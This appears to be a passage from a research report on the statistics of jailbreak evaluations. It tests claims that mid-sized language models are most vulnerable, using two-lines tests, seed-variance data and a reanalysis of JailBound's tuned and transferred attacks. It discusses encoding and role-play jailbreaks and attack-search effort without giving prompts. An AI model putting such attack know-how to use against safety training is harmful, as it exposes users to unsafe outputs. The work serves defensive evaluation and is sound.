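The usual test for a peak fits a quadratic, y = k + mx + nx², and checks whether n is significantly negative. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) explains why this test fails. A quadratic that bends must eventually turn around, so it cannot describe a curve that rises and then levels off. The test can mistake a logarithm, which never stops rising, for a curve with a peak. In some realistic simulations with no U-shape, the test found one every time.

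In the example below, ten equally spaced models face the same encoding. In scenario A, success levels off. In scenario B, it falls.

| Capability | A: success (%) | A: quadratic fit (%) | B: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 28 | 26.2 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 36.2 | 40 |
| 4 | 47 | 44.2 | 47 |
| 5 | 51 | 50.2 | 51 |
| 6 | 52 | 54.3 | 52 |
| 7 | 54 | 56.4 | 46 |
| 8 | 53 | 56.5 | 41 |
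| 9 | 55 | 54.7 | 33 |
| 10 | 54 | 51.0 | 28 |

In scenario A, the quadratic term is significant (p < 0.001) and the fitted curve drops by almost 6 points after its peak, even though the data contain no such drop.

A two-lines test fits one straight line to the weaker models and another to the stronger ones. The test supports a peak only if the first slope is positive, the second is negative and each is statistically significant. If we split the example after the fifth model, the first slope is 10.1 points per step in both scenarios, with a standard error of 1.6. The second slope is +0.5 in scenario A and −6.1 in scenario B, with standard errors of about 0.3, so only scenario B passes.

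The lines don't have to match the true curve, because each one only estimates the average slope over its part of the range. Simonsohn adds several practical rules:

- The lines must be free to leave a gap where they meet. Forcing them to join can produce many false peaks.
- The breakpoint should give more data to the line with the weaker evidence. Simonsohn calls this the "Robin Hood" procedure. Splitting at the top of the quadratic was the least effective method tested.
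- The standard errors should allow for more noise in one part of the range than another. Without this correction, one reader found an example with a false positive rate of about 20%.

A quadratic regression can produce a false peak. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a survey of 188 workers that had reported an inverted U between AI use and creativity. The quadratic term was significant, but the two-lines test gave p = 0.81. On a seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the answers lay between 1 and 2 and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. The steep rise among the many light users had forced the fitted curve down among the few heavy users. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the decline disappeared.

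Jailbreak studies can easily have the same imbalance, because small open models are plentiful and take little compute to test. The quadratic curves that Huang and colleagues fitted to graded encodings also need a two-lines test, although passing it would show only that vulnerability rises and then falls with attack difficulty.

The test also needs enough models on each side. A line fitted separately to three models has one residual degree of freedom, so its slope must be nearly 13 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. With five models, about 3.2 times is enough. Estimating the noise from both lines together lowers these thresholds, but assumes the noise is similar on both sides.

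*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested only seven models, so even a rank correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

### How one model per size can produce a false peak

Most studies test one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) at each size, so any luck in how that model turned out looks like an effect of size. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much luck is involved.

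Chang and colleagues began with 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained, each on one of 25 collections of text, or data recipes. Each recipe had three pretraining runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge labelled whether each reply was a refusal.

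Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts. Their per-prompt non-refusal rates had an average correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models with the same recipe but different pretraining seeds, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the recipe also differed. Even when pretraining was repeated with the same seed, the correlation was only 0.844, because small differences in computation made the runs diverge.

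These figures concern which prompts succeed, but a curve of attack success against model size depends on how often prompts succeed overall. That rate also varied by chance. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the differences between models in average non-refusal, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Estimating a recipe's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and using three pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99 points.

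Measurement noise can create a false peak. Suppose that attack success rises with model size and then stays level across a family's four largest models. If all four measurements are equally noisy, the largest model has only a one-in-four chance of scoring highest, so three times out of four the results will appear to peak and then decline. With a standard error of 3.44 points, the apparent decline from the highest score to the largest model's averages about 5 points.

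More training runs also make a real decline easier to detect. If success falls by 3 points per step across five model sizes, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 1.1 points with one run per size and 0.6 with three, counting only random variation between training runs.

Tests of a single attack can be less reliable than these averages suggest. The study compared 91 published jailbreak templates on 5 to 24 prompts each. The same template was the most successful on two models only 27% of the time when the models came from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% when only the safety-training seed differed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another pretraining run about a quarter of the time.

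The 3.44-point figure may not apply to larger models or other kinds of safety training. The study also measured how often models failed to refuse, not how often they gave harmful answers, and its judge missed many refusals. Human checks lowered the estimated average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. If the judge's error varied with model size, it could produce a larger false peak than chance variation in training.

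Few evaluators can afford to repeat pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Testing more model families is cheaper, but differences between developers add to the noise.

### Are mid-sized models the most vulnerable?

In November 2026, *JailBound* reported that vulnerability peaked at 14B for Qwen2.5, 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma, but it tested only one model per size and gave no error bars. Only one Qwen2.5 model, one Gemma model and two Qwen3.5 models were larger than the peak size for their family. A two-lines test within a family is therefore impossible for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, because a slope can't be estimated from one point, and practically useless for Qwen3.5.

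Chance could also produce a peak between the smallest and largest models in all three families. The families had six, five and five models, so if size had no effect and the scores were in random order, this would happen about 24% of the time.

From the peak to the next larger model, success dropped by 45 points in Qwen2.5, 27 in Qwen3.5 and 28 in Gemma. Training luck of the size Chang and colleagues measured could not explain falls this large, even with the sampling error from 169 attacks per model. But luck could easily shift a peak to a neighbouring size. For example, Gemma's 12B model scored only 5 points above the 9B one.

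The Qwen2.5 results also fall from 38.4% at 0.5B to 19.8% at 1.5B before they rise, which does not fit a single peak. *JailBound* did not measure comprehension, so it cannot show whether the large models understood the attacks and refused or the attacks suited them less well.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) tested a related idea. Kwon trained a detector to find signs of harm in a model's internal activity, then applied it to disguised requests. The signs remained under role play but disappeared under encodings that the model could not decode. Kwon had preregistered a prediction that this blind spot would shrink steadily as models grew, but a test at three scales refuted it.

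That result does not establish a peak. If the order of the three models were random, a prediction of steady shrinkage would fail five times out of six. Kwon also treats the result as exploratory, because the findings for individual disguises were not comparable across models. The test concerned internal signs of harm, not how attack success changed with scale. The result is still a reason to measure comprehension at every model size, because an evaluator who estimates missing sizes from a smooth curve may be wrong.

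### One attack or the best attack

As with the graded encodings, each attack may weaken against more capable models while an attacker who can switch attacks does as well as before. The next table uses the values from the worked example for the two-step model and adds a third encoding that is stronger and harder to decode.

| Capability c | d = 0, s = 1 | d = 2, s = 3 | d = 4, s = 5 | Best of the three |
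|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At c = 3, the easiest encoding succeeds 12% of the time, well past its peak, while the next one succeeds 44% of the time. Each encoding's success rate rises and then falls, but the best available attack succeeds at about the same rate from c = 0 to c = 5. Its success rate drops at c = 6 only because the list contains no harder encoding. A fall among the strongest models can therefore mean that nobody has built a hard enough attack yet.

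A fixed attack is the right choice for testing the two-step model, because changing the attack along with the model would mix their effects. A buyer or regulator who wants to know whether a new model is safer also needs the best-attack curve.

*JailBound* reports enough results to compare the two approaches. The researchers sent the same initial prompts to every model, then tuned attacks separately to each open model. They also sent attacks tuned on Qwen2.5-14B unchanged to the others. They ran two versions of the tuning. The middle columns show the version that produced the reported peaks, and the last column gives the highest tuned or transferred result from either version. All figures are percentages.

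| Target model | Initial prompts | Tuned to this model | Transferred from Qwen2.5-14B | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 57.8 | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.4 | 71.6 | – | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.5 | 26.4 | 48.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4 | 71.6 | 52.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15.8 | 45.0 | 41.1 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.8 | 46.0 | 28.6 | 46.0 |
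| Gemma-3-12B | 22.4 | 65.4 | 36.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.2 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 43.7 |

Attacks tuned on Qwen2.5-32B worked about half as well against it as attacks tuned on a smaller model in the same family. A good search with direct access to the 32B model should have done at least as well, so much of the reported 45-point fall in attack success probably reflects a poor search. Using the highest result for each model shrinks the fall to 7 points, or about 1.4 standard errors when counting only sampling error. In another of the paper's comparisons, tuning on Qwen2.5-14B gave 64.5%, which would remove the fall entirely.

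The evidence for the other two families is somewhat better. Qwen3.5-9B was the most vulnerable of its family to every version of the attack, including the initial prompts, where it was more vulnerable than the 27B model by about four standard errors. Gemma's vulnerability still falls by 22 points in the last column, but by only 3 points with the transferred attacks. The results suggest that Qwen3.5-9B is unusually easy to attack, but don't establish that mid-sized models are the most vulnerable in general.

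A best-attack curve tends to be too high because it uses the highest of several noisy results, especially for models tested with more attacks. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best attack on half of the requests and scoring it on the other half. The search for attacks may also be less effective on some models, as it was at the shallow exits that Najmuldeen and Mousavi tested. Evaluators should report how far the search got on each model and continue it wherever results were still improving.

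### Validation on new families

The best check on a claimed peak is to predict one in models that had no part in finding it. Before testing those models, the evaluator should write down the attacks, capability score, breakpoint rule and expected location of the peak. The steps are then:

1. Leave out one whole family and fit the joint model to the others.
2. Measure the new family's capability and its comprehension of harmless encoded text.
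3. Predict attack success for each of its models, including the uncertainty about the family's offset.
4. Compare the predictions with those from two simpler methods: the attack's average success in the other families, and a straight line in log-odds.
5. Repeat with each of the other families left out.

The simple average is worth including because, in the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, a lookup of that kind predicted results for new model families better than the full IRT model did. The straight line is the more important comparison when testing for a peak. If the two-step model does not predict results for the strongest models in the new family better than the line does, the test has not shown that success falls.

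All versions of a base model should stay on the same side of the split, because Chang and colleagues found that two such versions fail on almost the same prompts.

A second check is to hold out the strongest models in every family and predict their results from the weaker ones. This kind of extrapolation failed for six of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Developers need to make similar predictions when planning tests for a model that does not exist yet.

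Pal recommends reporting absolute success rates under attack with their intervals, judge error rates for each model, and identical decoding settings for all of them. A claim about a peak also needs:

- the number of distinct models and training runs on each side of the breakpoint
- both slopes, with their intervals
- comprehension and compliance at each capability level
- separate curves for each fixed attack and for the best attack, with the search effort spent on each model
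- prediction errors for each family left out, next to those of the simpler methods

If the second slope is not significantly negative, the evaluator should report that the study found no peak within the range tested and give the slope's interval. An interval of −1 to +1 points per step all but rules out a steep fall, but one as wide as −15 to +10 provides almost no evidence about whether stronger models are safer.
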